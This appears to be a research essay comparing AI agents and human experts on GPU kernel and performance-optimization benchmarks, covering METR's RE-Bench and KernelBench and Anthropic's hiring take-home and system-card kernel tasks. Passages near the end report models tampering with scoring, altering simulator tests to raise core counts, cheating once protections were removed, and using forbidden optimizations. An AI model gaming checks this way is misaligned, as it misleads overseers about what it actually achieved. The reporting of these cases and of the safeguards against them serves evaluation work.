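|---|---|
| Fast and exact feedback makes many attempts worthwhile | Agents keep gaining from extra attempts on other kernels, and do worse where each test needs a long training run |
| A kernel is short and self-contained | Agents do worse on long kernels and large bodies of code |
| The models had read much GPU code, and many experts were not kernel specialists | Agents do worse on unfamiliar kernels and against specialists |
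| Developers train models on tasks that a computer can score | Newer models improve fastest on such tasks |
| Chance | The advantage doesn't recur in new tests |

More than one of these explanations can be true. METR's 2025 tests are relevant to all five, although METR didn't design them to tell the explanations apart.

### Fast and exact feedback

A kernel runs in milliseconds or less, so testing one is quick. The result is also easy to interpret, because it shows whether the kernel is correct and, if so, how long it takes to run.

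Most of the other RE-Bench tasks give slower or less clear feedback. In "Restricted architecture", a solver has to train a language model to find out whether a design without division works. If the loss is high, the design may be bad, or the training run may have been too short. Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution that for "Fix embedding", METR had shuffled the embedding layer so that each word had another word's numbers. A solver who worked out the shuffle could fully restore the model, but a poor loss doesn't show which words are in the wrong place.

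"Fine-tune GPT-2" requires reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding its better answers. Parikh called this kind of training notoriously finicky. The scaling law experiment is even harder to check, because the solver has to predict the loss of a large training run that the rules forbid. Agents tended to pick one set of numbers and, METR noted, did not think to try others.

Slow tests sharply reduce the number of attempts an agent can make. If writing and testing a kernel took one minute, an agent could test 480 versions in eight hours. If each test needed a half-hour training run, the agent could test only 16. These times are illustrative, but having fewer attempts would matter to the agents of 2024, which relied heavily on trial and error.

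Parikh pointed out that a solver without a visible score could write its own tests or estimate its progress, but thought this would be hard in general. An agent that misjudges its progress may throw away its best version and keep a worse one, a mistake that timing each version prevents on the kernel task.

But feedback can't be the whole explanation. "Optimize LLM Foundry" is also scored on running time, and o1-preview didn't beat every expert there. Its script copies a model, changes its format and fine-tunes it, so each test takes longer than a kernel test and there are more parts to get wrong. "Rust code contests" is also scored automatically and needs no GPU, and o1-preview didn't come first there either.

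### METR's KernelBench study

METR's February 2025 study of KernelBench provides much better evidence on the value of repeated attempts. In each problem, an agent received a piece of a neural network written in ordinary PyTorch and had to write a faster version that gave the same outputs. METR ran everything on a single H100.

KernelBench has four levels of difficulty. METR left out the 20 problems in Level 4, which require reading large bodies of code, and removed 45 of the other 250 as flawed. It then added a fifth level of 14 problems from newer systems, including DeepSeek-V3, Meta's Llama models and the video generator Hunyuan, for a total of 219 problems.

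Many of the removed problems could be passed without doing the intended computation. One type took the average of a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. The average of *n* such numbers is always 1/*n*, so a kernel could skip the softmax and still return the right answer. Other problems had outputs between −0.01 and 0.01. KernelBench accepts errors of up to 0.01, so a kernel that returned only zeros would have passed. Fast feedback on problems like these would have rewarded agents for useless kernels.

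METR's scaffold, KernelAgent, used a tree search that ran eight attempts in parallel, up to a total of 300 per problem. New attempts could build on earlier ones that had produced fast kernels, unlike the repeated runs in RE-Bench. KernelAgent also gave the models documentation for Triton and CUDA.

For each problem, METR took the best speedup from all the attempts. If every attempt was slower than the original code, it recorded a speedup of 1×. It then took the geometric mean over all problems. A bad attempt therefore could not lower the result, which suits agents that fail often but sometimes do very well.

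OpenAI's o3-mini reached an average speedup of 1.81× on its own, matching the combined best results of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, although it was only a few months newer. Taking the best kernel from any model raised the average to 2.01×. The original KernelBench runs, at 1.05×, had done worse than PyTorch's compiler, which speeds up code automatically.

Depending on the agent, 69% to 95% of problems ran faster by more than 2%, METR's threshold for measurement noise. With the best result from any agent on each problem, 93% ran more than 5% faster. About 5% of them, or a dozen problems, had a 6.5× speedup, and the largest speedup was 30×. Some 80% of the best solutions used Triton or CUDA, and these were much faster than the best PyTorch solutions, so most of the agents' success came from writing kernels rather than tidying up the original code.

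Speedups rose with the number of attempts in a smooth power law, so each doubling of attempts brought a similar proportional gain. Going from 150 attempts to 300 would therefore help about as much as going from one to two, but would take 150 extra attempts instead of one. Speedups were still rising at 300 attempts, as the feedback explanation predicts, because an agent can build on its faster kernels only if feedback shows which ones they are.

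The study didn't isolate the effect of feedback, though, because KernelAgent differed from the original test in its prompts, documentation and budget as well as its search. A direct test would give the same agents the same number of attempts but hide the running times from some of them.

METR also calculated that o3-mini's work would pay for itself, on average, after 27 hours of H100 use. At a speedup of 1.81×, a job that used to take 27 hours takes about 15, which saves 12 hours. At Labenz's rough price of $2 an hour for an H100, that saves around $24, close to what METR spent on some of its agent runs. If an engineer charged $2,000 for the same speedup, the original job would need to take about 2,200 hours, or three months on one GPU, to justify the cost. Agents can therefore be worth using on projects too small to justify hiring a performance engineer, even if an engineer would write a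 better kernel.

### What KernelBench leaves open

No human expert attempted METR's problems, so the study shows only that agents could improve a wide range of code, not that they were better at it than people.

The starting code was plain PyTorch, which also made large speedups easier. Small research groups typically use code like this, but a company running a model for millions of users will usually have optimized its kernels already. METR's problems had fixed input sizes and covered running a finished model but not training one. They also used only one GPU, so they didn't involve moving data between GPUs, which large AI systems have to do.

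The agents failed to adapt FlashAttention 2, an attention kernel written by human experts, perhaps partly because their budgets were tiny. METR thought leading laboratories spent about 100,000 times as much optimizing each model architecture. Even so, METR doubted that a similar agent could ever write such a kernel.

### Short and self-contained programs

The failure with FlashAttention 2 fits the idea that agents did well on the prefix sum partly because it was small. A solver can rewrite an entire short kernel and test it all at once. In a larger program, a change in one file can break something in another, and the agent may have to remember decisions it made hours earlier.

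The scaffold may also be part of the reason, since o1-preview did best with AIDE, which edits a single Python file. A Triton kernel fits naturally into one file. Repairing a model's weights or managing several training runs through a single script is more awkward.

But all the RE-Bench tasks are fairly self-contained. Parikh said that most keep their code in one place and that METR can easily reset them. Being self-contained therefore can't explain why the kernel task stood out from the other six, though its shortness might. Results on KernelBench suggest that length alone doesn't always stop agents, since solutions to METR's Level 5 problems averaged 500 lines, much longer than a simple prefix sum.

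Five hundred lines is still small for a software project, and METR excluded from Level 4 the problems that required agents to read a large code library. The study therefore left out the cases that would best show how much short, isolated problems help agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's study of how task length affects agents, found that agents did much worse on less structured, "messier" tasks. These tasks can have unclear goals as well as more code, so the finding doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from size.

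### What the models had read and who the experts were

On the kernel task, o1-preview could use published knowledge, since Triton and the main methods for prefix sums had been public for years. The agents don't seem to have looked anything up, so o1-preview probably relied on what it had learned in training.

That kind of knowledge was less useful in "Restricted architecture" because, as Parikh put it, nobody on the internet had tried to build a language model under such rules. On the prefix sum task, an agent could combine published methods in different ways and time them to find the fastest combination.

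METR tested the value of examples more directly in its KernelBench study. It fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,200 of the agents' best solutions to problems in Levels 1 to 3, then tested it on Level 5. This closed almost all of the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini. GPT-4o had therefore done worse partly because it lacked training on good kernels. But the fine-tuned model still did much worse on four problems from DeepSeek-V3 than on the rest of Level 5. METR warned that the sample was small, and these problems may have been harder as well as less familiar.

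FlashAttention 2 was open source, so the models may well have seen its code, but METR's agents couldn't adapt it. Knowledge of published techniques probably helps most when the pieces are simple enough to recombine and test.

The explanation also depends on the experts, many of whom may rarely have written a kernel. The experts METR recruited through its professional networks, including engineers who had worked at leading AI laboratories, generally scored highest across RE-Bench, so the human scores depended on whom METR could recruit.

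A shortage of specialists would matter more for kernels than for fine-tuning a language model, which many of the participants had probably done before. This could make the agents look unusually good on kernels even if they were equally good at every task. To test this, METR would need to give the prefix sum task to engineers who write GPU code every day, and RE-Bench has no separate group of them. I think the shortage explains a good part of the 2024 result.

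### Training on tasks that a computer can score

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts and a score for each, and a computer can easily score attempts at writing a kernel. Developers could therefore have trained their models on many kernel problems before METR tested them, but they rarely publish lists of their training tasks.

In April 2025, METR tested early versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and estimated their time horizons. An agent's time horizon is how long people need for the tasks it completes half the time. According to OpenAI, the estimates were about 90 minutes for o3 and 75 minutes for o4-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released less than two months earlier, had a time horizon of 54 minutes.

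The results on RE-Bench, where METR used only five tasks, were less impressive. Online commenters noted that o4-mini's gain over earlier models came from the kernel task alone, while o3's average looked no better than older models' averages. METR gave zero to runs that tampered with the scoring, which may have lowered o3's average. One commenter asked whether OpenAI had fine-tuned its models on kernel optimization to do well on the benchmark, but offered no evidence beyond the uneven scores.

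In the forum discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, METR's Thomas Kwa guessed that time horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks that computers can score, and every seven months on more realistic work. Over a year, doubling every three and a half months multiplies the time horizon by about 11, while doubling every seven months multiplies it by a little over 3.

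One of Kwa's reasons was that, from personal experience, the gap between models' ability on well-defined tasks and their usefulness in METR's own code seemed to be growing. Kwa also observed that doubling every four months was faster than progress in most other areas. But the difference might not last, because labs could get better at applying reinforcement learning to realistic work, or its benefits could start to run out.

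This forecast covers every RE-Bench task, since they all have automatic scores, so on its own it doesn't explain why o4-mini improved on kernels but not on the other four tasks. Scoring time might explain the difference. A developer can score thousands of kernels in the time it takes to score a few training runs, so a model is likely to get much more practice with kernels. If so, fast feedback helped the agents both while developers trained the models and while the agents worked on METR's task.

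### Chance

RE-Bench has seven tasks and about ten expert attempts at each, so a surprising result on one task could be luck. Suppose that an agent had only a 10% chance of taking first place on any given task. The chance that it would do so on at least one of the seven would be

$$1 - 0.9^7 \approx 0.52$$

People noticed the kernel task because an agent had won it. If o1-preview had won "Fix embedding" instead, they might now be explaining why agents are good at repairing models.

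The kernel task stood out again in the April 2025 tests, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But if one of the five tasks had stood out at random, there was a 20% chance it would be the kernel task. The two results also weren't fully independent, because OpenAI made both models and may have trained them in similar ways. The comparisons differed too, since o1-preview had beaten human experts, while o4-mini had improved on earlier models.

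Several models sped up most of more than 200 KernelBench problems, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Agents clearly could write useful kernels. But KernelBench has no human results, so it doesn't rule out the possibility that luck or a weak group of experts made the agents' advantage on kernels look larger than it was.

### Later models on RE-Bench

Agents have since improved across RE-Bench. Stanford AIMS Lab compiled the pass rates below from METR's released logs. Each run counts as either a success or a failure.

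| Model | RE-Bench pass rate |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3% |
| o4-mini | 18% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

o1-preview wrote the fastest kernel in 2024, but its low figure shows that its best run was far better than its typical one. Progress was uneven, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet passing less often than its predecessor and GPT-5.3-Codex less often than GPT-5. In the logs, o3 was well ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although o3's average score had looked weak in April 2025. A model with a few excellent runs and many failures can have a higher pass rate than a consistently mediocre model with the same average score.

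Changes in METR's methods complicate comparisons between old and new models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR switched testing software and revised the wider set of tasks, correcting confusing instructions and scoring errors. Such changes may explain small differences in pass rates, but probably not a rise from 9% to 97%.

The 97% may still overstate how well Claude Opus 4.6 would do on new problems. METR keeps about 85% of its wider task set private, and most models have similar time horizons with or without the public tasks. But METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon falls by 40% without them, mainly because of the model's high RE-Bench scores. The model may have encountered the tasks or discussions of them in training, or it may simply be very good at this type of work.

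METR has used a method that could help distinguish between these explanations. When it tested DeepSeek-V3 on science questions, it also gave the model reworded versions and questions that had never been public. The model's scores held up, which made memorization an unlikely explanation. A new kernel task of similar difficulty would allow the same comparison for Opus 4.6.

Kernels no longer stand out in the strongest model's pass rates. Opus 4.6 passed 97.4% of METR's runs overall. If those runs were spread evenly over the seven tasks, it passed at least 82% on every task, so its pass rate on kernels was at most 18 percentage points higher than on any other task. Opus 4.5's overall rate of 62% allows a much larger gap. Under the same assumption, it could have passed every kernel run and 56% of the rest, or done worse on kernels than on any other task.

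A pass rate near 100% also doesn't show how far above the passing score an agent scored. Opus 4.6 might barely pass one task and far exceed the best expert on another. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its expanded task set as nearly saturated, so measuring how far ahead the newest agents are, on kernels or other tasks, requires longer and harder problems.

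## 2024 to 2026: Anthropic's timed hiring test for performance engineers

Since early 2024, Anthropic has given applicants for its performance engineering jobs a timed take-home optimization problem, which it has also given to its Claude models. About 1,000 candidates have completed the test, compared with the 61 people in RE-Bench. Tristan Hume, a lead on Anthropic's performance optimization team, designed the test and has had to replace it twice because new Claude models did too well on it (*Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, 2026).

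### The simulated chip and the tree

Candidates write code for a fictional chip simulated in Python. Hume gave it features of real accelerators such as Google's TPUs. The score is the number of clock cycles the code takes, so lower is better. The chip can start several instructions in each cycle if none depends on another's result. Its vector instructions apply one operation to eight numbers at once. Candidates manage the small on-chip memory by hand, as CUDA programmers traditionally do.

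*I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026), an outside entrant's account, gives the chip's limits in the version of the test that Anthropic later released to the public. In one cycle, the chip can do 12 single operations and 6 vector operations, for a total of 60 calculations, but it can start only two reads from main memory.

The code has to move 256 numbers down a binary tree, in which each node holds a number and leads to two nodes below it. At each node, the code combines the moving number with the node's number and scrambles the result using a fixed formula. The number then goes left if the result is even and right if it is odd. Each number takes 16 steps, but the tree has only 11 levels, so a number that reaches the bottom starts again from the top. Hume chose a problem from outside deep learning because most performance engineers hadn't yet worked on neural networks.

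The released version starts with code that does one thing at a time and takes 147,734 cycles. Packing instructions together and using vectors reduces the count quickly, but then memory reads seem to limit further gains. With 256 numbers taking 16 steps each, the code has to look up 4,096 node values. At two reads per cycle, that takes at least 2,048 cycles.

*Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, a blog post about the released version, explains how to get below the floor of 2,048 cycles. All 256 numbers begin at the top node, so the code can read that node's value once and reuse it. The second level has only two possible values, so the code can keep both on the chip and select the right one for each number. The number of possible values doubles at every level, so reading from memory is faster further down. The top four levels account for 8 of the 16 steps, because each number passes through them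 twice. Replacing those reads lowers the floor to 1,024 cycles.

The outside entrant recorded what each improvement was worth:

| Change to the code | Cycles afterwards |
|---|---|
| Instructions packed together, every node value read from memory | 2,107 |
| Top level of the tree kept on the chip | 1,860 |
| Second level kept on the chip | 1,722 |
| Third level kept on the chip | 1,655 |
| Fourth level kept on the chip, work reordered so that it fits | 1,548 |
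| Faster setup at the start | 1,498 |
| Idle single-number units given part of the vector work | 1,240 |
| Last few inputs reordered | 1,218 |

At first, keeping the fourth level on the chip needed about 1,900 places in a memory that has 1,536. The entrant solved this by reordering the work, and called the result a lucky coincidence. As with METR's prefix sum, it was hard to predict which arrangement would be fastest without running them.

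### The four-hour version

Hume wrote the test in two weeks in late 2023, when Anthropic was buying chips faster than it could hire people to program them. Candidates had four hours. The first version also had several processor cores to divide the work among, and a bug that candidates had to find before they could start.

Anthropic normally asks candidates not to use AI on take-home tests, but it allowed AI on this one. Hume reasoned that a long problem would be hard for AI to finish alone, so candidates could use AI as they would at work and still have to show their own skill.

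The test seems to have picked out good engineers. One early candidate scored far above everyone else and, soon after being hired, worked around a compiler bug that was blocking a model launch. Several of Anthropic's best performance engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees and got their jobs largely because of their scores. However, the test required no specialist knowledge, and many of the 1,000 candidates were probably not experts. Beating most of them is much easier than beating the dozens of people Anthropic hired.

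Hume estimated that by May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored better by handing the whole problem to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Hume then tried an early copy of Claude Opus 4, which produced faster code than almost all candidates had managed in four hours. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a better guide to everyday use than RE-Bench's kernel result, which rested on one exceptional run, because it concerned what an ordinary candidate could expect from delegating.

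### The two-hour version

The strongest candidates could still beat Opus 4, so Hume kept the problem but gave candidates code already optimized to the point where Opus 4 began to struggle. According to the notes Anthropic (2026) published with the challenge, this code took 18,532 cycles, about an eighth of the original count. Hume also added features to the chip and removed the extra cores, which Claude could already exploit.

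Anthropic cut the time limit from four hours to two because candidates found it hard to set aside four hours, which was delaying hiring by weeks. The shorter limit probably helped Claude, because candidates typically spent half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem. If reading took an hour in both versions, the time left for optimizing fell from three hours to one. A slow start had also hurt the experts at RE-Bench's two-hour mark.

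The new version lasted several months. In late 2025, Hume watched an early copy of Claude Opus 4.5 work on it in Claude Code. The model reached Anthropic's passing score in under an hour, then stopped because it concluded that memory speed made further progress impossible. Most people reach the same conclusion. Hume told the model what cycle count was achievable, and after thinking for a while it found the trick that gets around the limit. After two hours, its score matched the best any candidate had achieved in that time.

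Hume doesn't say what the trick was, but keeping the top of the tree on the chip fits the account. Opus 4.5 finished at 1,790 cycles, which is impossible if every node value needs its own read. Other solvers seem to have stalled near the 2,048-cycle floor. Opus 4 got no lower than 2,164 cycles after many hours. *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve* describes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 2,160 cycles in half an hour, for about $3, and barely improved over the next two hours. Both scores are within 6% of the floor, so these models' solutions probably packed instructions well but still read each node value separately.

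Opus 4.5 tied the best candidate's score, but both had help. Hume told the model that the limit could be beaten, but not how. Most candidates who got that far didn't realize it could be beaten. The best candidate, a very good engineer, relied heavily on an older model, Claude 4, and steered it. Anthropic gives no best score for candidates who worked without AI, so the test doesn't show how Opus 4.5 compares with an engineer working alone.

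Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI from the test. Hume didn't want to, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because engineers use AI on the job. Others suggested hiring only people who did much better than Claude Code alone. Hume worried that Claude worked so fast that candidates who were still reading the problem would always be catching up with what it had done, and that their best strategy might be to sit back and watch.

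### What extra hours were worth

Anthropic also ran its models in a harness, a scaffold that spends more computing power on a problem than a single session does. The notes with the released challenge list the results, all from the starting code of 18,532 cycles:

| Model and conditions | Cycles | Speedup over the starting code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours in the harness | 2,164 | 8.6× |
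| Claude Opus 4.5, casual two-hour session | 1,790 | 10.4× |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2 hours in the harness | 1,579 | 11.7× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, many more than 2 hours in the harness | 1,548 | 12.0× |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours in the harness | 1,487 | 12.5× |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved harness | 1,363 | 13.6× |

Increasing Opus 4.5's time from 2 hours to 11.5 reduced its cycle count from 1,579 to 1,487, or about 6%. Moving from a casual session to the harness, with the same two-hour limit, had reduced the count by 12%. The improved harness later reduced it by another 8%, though Anthropic doesn't say how much of that came from a longer run.

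The 6% gain from the extra 9.5 hours looks small partly because cycles become harder to remove as the code gets faster. Solvers have since reached 864 cycles on the released challenge, so 715 of Opus 4.5's 1,579 cycles were avoidable, and the extra time removed 92 of them, or about 13%. That is still a small improvement for nearly six times the time, and it resembles the plateau that RE-Bench's agents reached within a single long run.

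Candidates and the harness both had two hours of clock time, but the harness probably used more total working time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the November 2025 launch announcement, reported that the model had scored higher than any candidate ever within the two-hour limit. A footnote adds that this result came from running several attempts in parallel and selecting among them. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it ran. In the casual session, which is much closer to a candidate's two hours, Opus 4.5 only tied the best human score.

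The human score is also the best of many attempts, though Anthropic hasn't said how many of the 1,000 candidates took the two-hour version, which it used for only a few months.

### The human record without a time limit

Some candidates kept working after their time ran out because they were enjoying the problem. The best of these submissions included small compilers that automatically worked out which instructions should run in which cycle. Hume wrote that, as of January 2026, the fastest human solution was substantially better than anything Claude had achieved, even with a great deal of computing time. The same claim appears in the challenge notes, but Anthropic won't reveal the record.

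A footnote in the launch announcement seems to contradict this, stating that without a time limit, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code "matched the best-ever human candidate". That cannot mean it matched the fastest solution anyone had ever submitted, because Hume wrote two months later that people were still well ahead.

The two statements are compatible if the footnote compared an untimed model with the best candidate under the time limit. Hume's account supports this reading. He also describes Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, and says it matched the best two-hour score. The overall record belongs to someone who worked for longer. That record could also have been set after the launch, but this is less likely because Hume describes the long submissions as part of the test's early history.

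On this reading, the crossover point for the best human was somewhere above two hours in early 2026. Anthropic doesn't say how long the record took, so the exact point is unknown. Most people would not overtake the model just by having more time. *Optimizing Anthropic's VLIW SIMD Assignment* (2026) describes how one person reached 1,524 cycles after four days on the released challenge. That beats Opus 4.5's two-hour score in the harness but not its score after 11.5 hours.

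### Two attempts at a replacement

Hume needed a problem that Opus 4.5 couldn't solve and a person could solve in a reasonable time. The first attempt came from one of the harder kernel optimizations Hume had done at Anthropic. It involved transposing data (swapping the rows and columns of a grid of numbers) in a TPU's two-dimensional registers. The difficulty was bank conflicts. Fast memory is divided into banks, and simultaneous requests to the same bank have to wait for each other.

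Opus 4.5 found a solution that hadn't occurred to Hume. It rewrote the whole program so that the data didn't need to be transposed. This would not have worked in the original TPU kernel, so Hume changed the problem to rule it out. Claude then made some progress but missed the most efficient solution, and Hume seemed to have a new test. As a last check, Hume gave Claude a larger thinking budget, and it solved the problem.

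Hume's explanation is that Claude had seen plenty of relevant material in training, because engineers on many kinds of hardware have struggled with transposition and bank conflicts. Hume himself had worked out the solution from first principles.

For the second attempt, Hume looked for something that few people had written about, and drew on puzzle games by the studio Zachtronics, in which players program tiny machines with strange restrictions. In one, *Shenzhen I/O*, each chip holds about ten instructions and can store only one or two numbers, so a good player may save space by using the program's current position as a form of memory. Hume wrote similar puzzles with a very small instruction set and asked candidates to use as few instructions as possible.

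Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume gave it, which was of medium to high difficulty. Hume then wrote more puzzles, and colleagues confirmed that people less familiar with them than Hume could still beat Claude. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work. One of Hume's most capable colleagues scored higher than any candidate so far, which suggests that the top candidate score can understate what the best engineers can do.

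The two results fit the idea that agents do well on kernels partly because their models were trained on so much text about them. But the puzzles also give solvers less feedback on failed attempts than the transposition problem does, because Hume supplied no debugging tools and the starting code checks only whether a solution is valid. Candidates can build their own tools or have an AI model build them, and Hume wanted to see whether they would. Claude's failure could therefore come from weaker feedback as well as unfamiliar instructions.

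Claude's failure on the puzzles may also depend on how long it was allowed to think. It had seemed unable to solve the transposition problem until Hume let it think for longer, and Hume doesn't report trying this on the puzzles. Anthropic hasn't released the puzzles, so outsiders can't try them on newer models. Hume wrote of being curious how long the new test would last.

Other teams at Anthropic have stopped using such tests. Rieseberg (2026), a hiring manager there, describes in *Hunger beats tenure* dropping coding interviews in October 2026 because Claude had become better than people at small coding challenges and the results no longer predicted who would do well. Those challenges involved ordinary programming, so they don't show whether Claude can now solve Hume's puzzles.

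### The released challenge since January 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic released the old problem for anyone to try without a time limit, and invited people who got below 1,487 cycles to send in their code and a résumé. The released version starts from the slow code, which takes 147,734 cycles, but it uses the chip from the two-hour test, so final scores are comparable to those from that test.

Newer models soon beat Opus 4.5. In March 2026, *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test* reported a single session with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, in which the user typed about five short sentences. The investment firm Paradigm runs a public leaderboard and lists some reference runs by other models in *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*. The table adds Opus 4.5's casual session for comparison.

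| Model | Time | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours | 1,790 |
| GPT-5.4 | About 2 hours | 1,523 |
| GLM 5.2 | 3 hours | 1,990 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 hours | 1,378 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 hours | 999 |
| GLM 5.2, working iteratively | 48 hours | 1,404 |

Fable 5 took as long as the first candidates had in 2024, and its code needed 44% fewer cycles than the best human solution written in two hours. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, gained much more from extra time than Opus 4.5 had. Given 16 times as long, it cut its cycle count by 29%, although the longer run also used a different way of working. Paradigm warns that these are single runs and that repeating them may give different results.

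The new scores can't be compared fairly with those of the 2025 candidates. Since January 2026, people have published detailed explanations of good solutions, including the memory trick. A model trained after that may have been trained on them, and an agent with web access could look them up. Candidates who took the test before its release had no such help. GPT-5.4's user also gave it a target by telling it not to stop until it got below 1,000 cycles.

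It still stopped several times, and the user had to tell it to keep going. It eventually reached 1,347 cycles, then made no more progress for an hour. The user switched to Claude Opus 4.6, which quickly reached 1,280 before it stalled too. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Agentic Evolution*, saw the same tendency to stop early. They allowed coding agents up to 100 rounds of improvement, but OpenAI's Codex agent got its best score, 1,667 cycles, in the fourth round. When they added a second agent that reviewed the work so far and changed the first agent's instructions, GPT-5.4 reached 1,138 cycles in 100 rounds, at about $1.23 a round. Another 100 rounds lowered that only to 1,121.

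Sharing work between agents also helped. In *CORAL*, Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran Opus 4.6 without internet access and let it save notes and reusable tools. One agent reached 1,350 cycles after 56 scored attempts. Without the notes and tools, it reached only 1,601. Four agents that could read each other's notes and code reached 1,103 after 596 attempts. They did better than the best of four agents working separately, so the gain didn't come only from running more agents. About a third of their attempts started from another agent's code, and these set a new best score almost twice as often as attempts overall. Parikh had suggested this kind of sharing for RE-Bench's agents.

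By October 2026, agents were close to the top of the public leaderboard. *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus and GPT models took turns on the same code and reached 878 cycles after about 34.5 hours. On October 8, the leading score was 864 cycles, and 878 would have tied for tenth place. The February entrant had estimated that the arithmetic alone takes 1,092 cycles, assuming 16 operations per number at each step. Both scores are below that estimate, so these solvers must have found ways to do less arithmetic.

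The leaderboard doesn't separate human work from AI work, so the gap between 878 and 864 is weak evidence about whether people are still ahead. Prithvish Baidya quotes a member of Paradigm who promoted the challenge as a test of how well people use AI tools. Baidya also describes a 1,340-cycle entry produced mostly by the fairly general compiler in tinygrad, an open-source neural network library. George Hotz, who leads tinygrad, offered a job interview to anyone who could beat that score with well-written code.

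Anthropic has not disclosed the human record, which could be above or below 864. In January 2026 it was substantially below 1,363, and *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* reported soon afterwards that scores under 1,000 were possible. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether Fable 5 and the later agents have beaten the record.

### Checking Anthropic's claims

Anthropic sells Claude and used the hiring test to advertise it, so it had an interest in a strong result. Hume's account is more candid than the launch announcement because it mentions the hint, the best candidate's use of Claude 4 and the faster human record. Results from outside the company also make the agents' scores believable, since GPT-5.4 reached 1,523 cycles in about two hours a few months later.

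The human scores are much harder to check than the agents' scores. Anthropic has not published the spread of candidates' scores, and "almost all" could mean 90% of them or 99%. Outsiders can run an agent on the released problem for two hours, but they can't recruit hundreds of people who want a job at Anthropic and haven't seen the answers.

A low cycle count can also be invalid. According to the challenge notes, every entry below 1,300 cycles on the first day was invalid because a language model had changed the tests. In one typical case, a model treated the simulator's single-core setting as a bug and raised the number of cores, although Anthropic had disabled multicore support on purpose. When Zhang and colleagues removed the protections around their scoring program, two of three runs ended in cheating. Paradigm guards against this by running the submitted code only to produce the list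 of instructions, which a separate trusted program scores on nine new sets of random inputs.

The simulator is simpler than a real chip. Every instruction finishes in one cycle, no cache affects the speed, and the same code always takes the same number of cycles. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* describes it as an acceptable stand-in for compiler work, though a better one without a time limit. On a real GPU, an engineer also has to work out why a kernel is slower than expected, using measurements that vary from run to run. Hume reports that Anthropic's performance engineers now spend much of their time on difficult debugging, designing systems and checking that they work correctly, none of which is easy to test in two hours.

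## 2025 and 2026: Converting agents' speedups into expert hours and dollars

In RE-Bench and Anthropic's hiring test, people worked on the same problems as the agents. Such comparisons are slow because each human result takes a skilled person hours of work. Two other methods estimate human performance instead of measuring it. Anthropic converts the speedup of an agent's kernel into the hours an expert would need to match it. METR estimates how much a company can spend on an agent before a person would have made more progress for the same money.

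### Anthropic's kernel task

Anthropic publishes a system card for each major model, describing the model's abilities and risks. Several cards from 2025 and 2026 include a task in which Claude has to make one kernel run faster. Anthropic used this and other research tasks to check that a model could not yet do the job of an entry-level AI researcher, since a model that did badly on them clearly could not. The threshold on the kernel task was a 100× speedup.

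Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 equates a 4× kernel speedup with about 1 hour of expert work and a 200× speedup with about 8 hours. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 also equates a 300× speedup with about 40 hours. Experts wrote reference solutions for most tasks in the set, but neither card explains how Anthropic arrived at the hours, what the kernel computes or which chip it runs on. The conversions apply only to this kernel. For a separate task, training a small language model faster, Anthropic equates a 4× speedup with 4 to 8 hours.

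| Model | Reported in | Best speedup | Rating in expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 252× | Between 8 and 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard scaffold | February 2026 | 190× | Just under 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, experimental scaffold | February 2026 | 427× | Over 40 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 399× | Over 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | July 2026 | 372× | Over 40 |
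| Claude Mythos 5 | July 2026 | 431× | Over 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 449× | Over 40 |

Anthropic has gradually stopped using the task because its models passed the highest human thresholds on most of the set. In May 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 said that the company no longer reported these results. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 included them again, but only to compare old and new models. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that the company didn't run the task at all. It instead reports results on CoBench, in which a model gets a past snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages and has to find the cause of a real problem that engineers solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower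 than that.

Anthropic had already dropped two versions of the kernel task that barred certain optimizations. Its scaffold repeatedly prompted Claude to consider whether it could do more, which often led it to use the forbidden optimizations. The scoring program didn't reject them, so the scores partly measured how readily a model broke the rules. Opus 4.6 also broke the rules consistently on two parts of the kernel test. The figures in the table come from a version without these restrictions.

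### How a small gain in speed turns a day into a week

Suppose that the starting kernel takes 1,200 milliseconds. Anthropic's three ratings then imply the following running times:

| Expert time | Speedup | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 1,200 ms |
| 1 hour | 4× | 300 ms |
| 8 hours | 200× | 6 ms |
| 40 hours | 300× | 4 ms |

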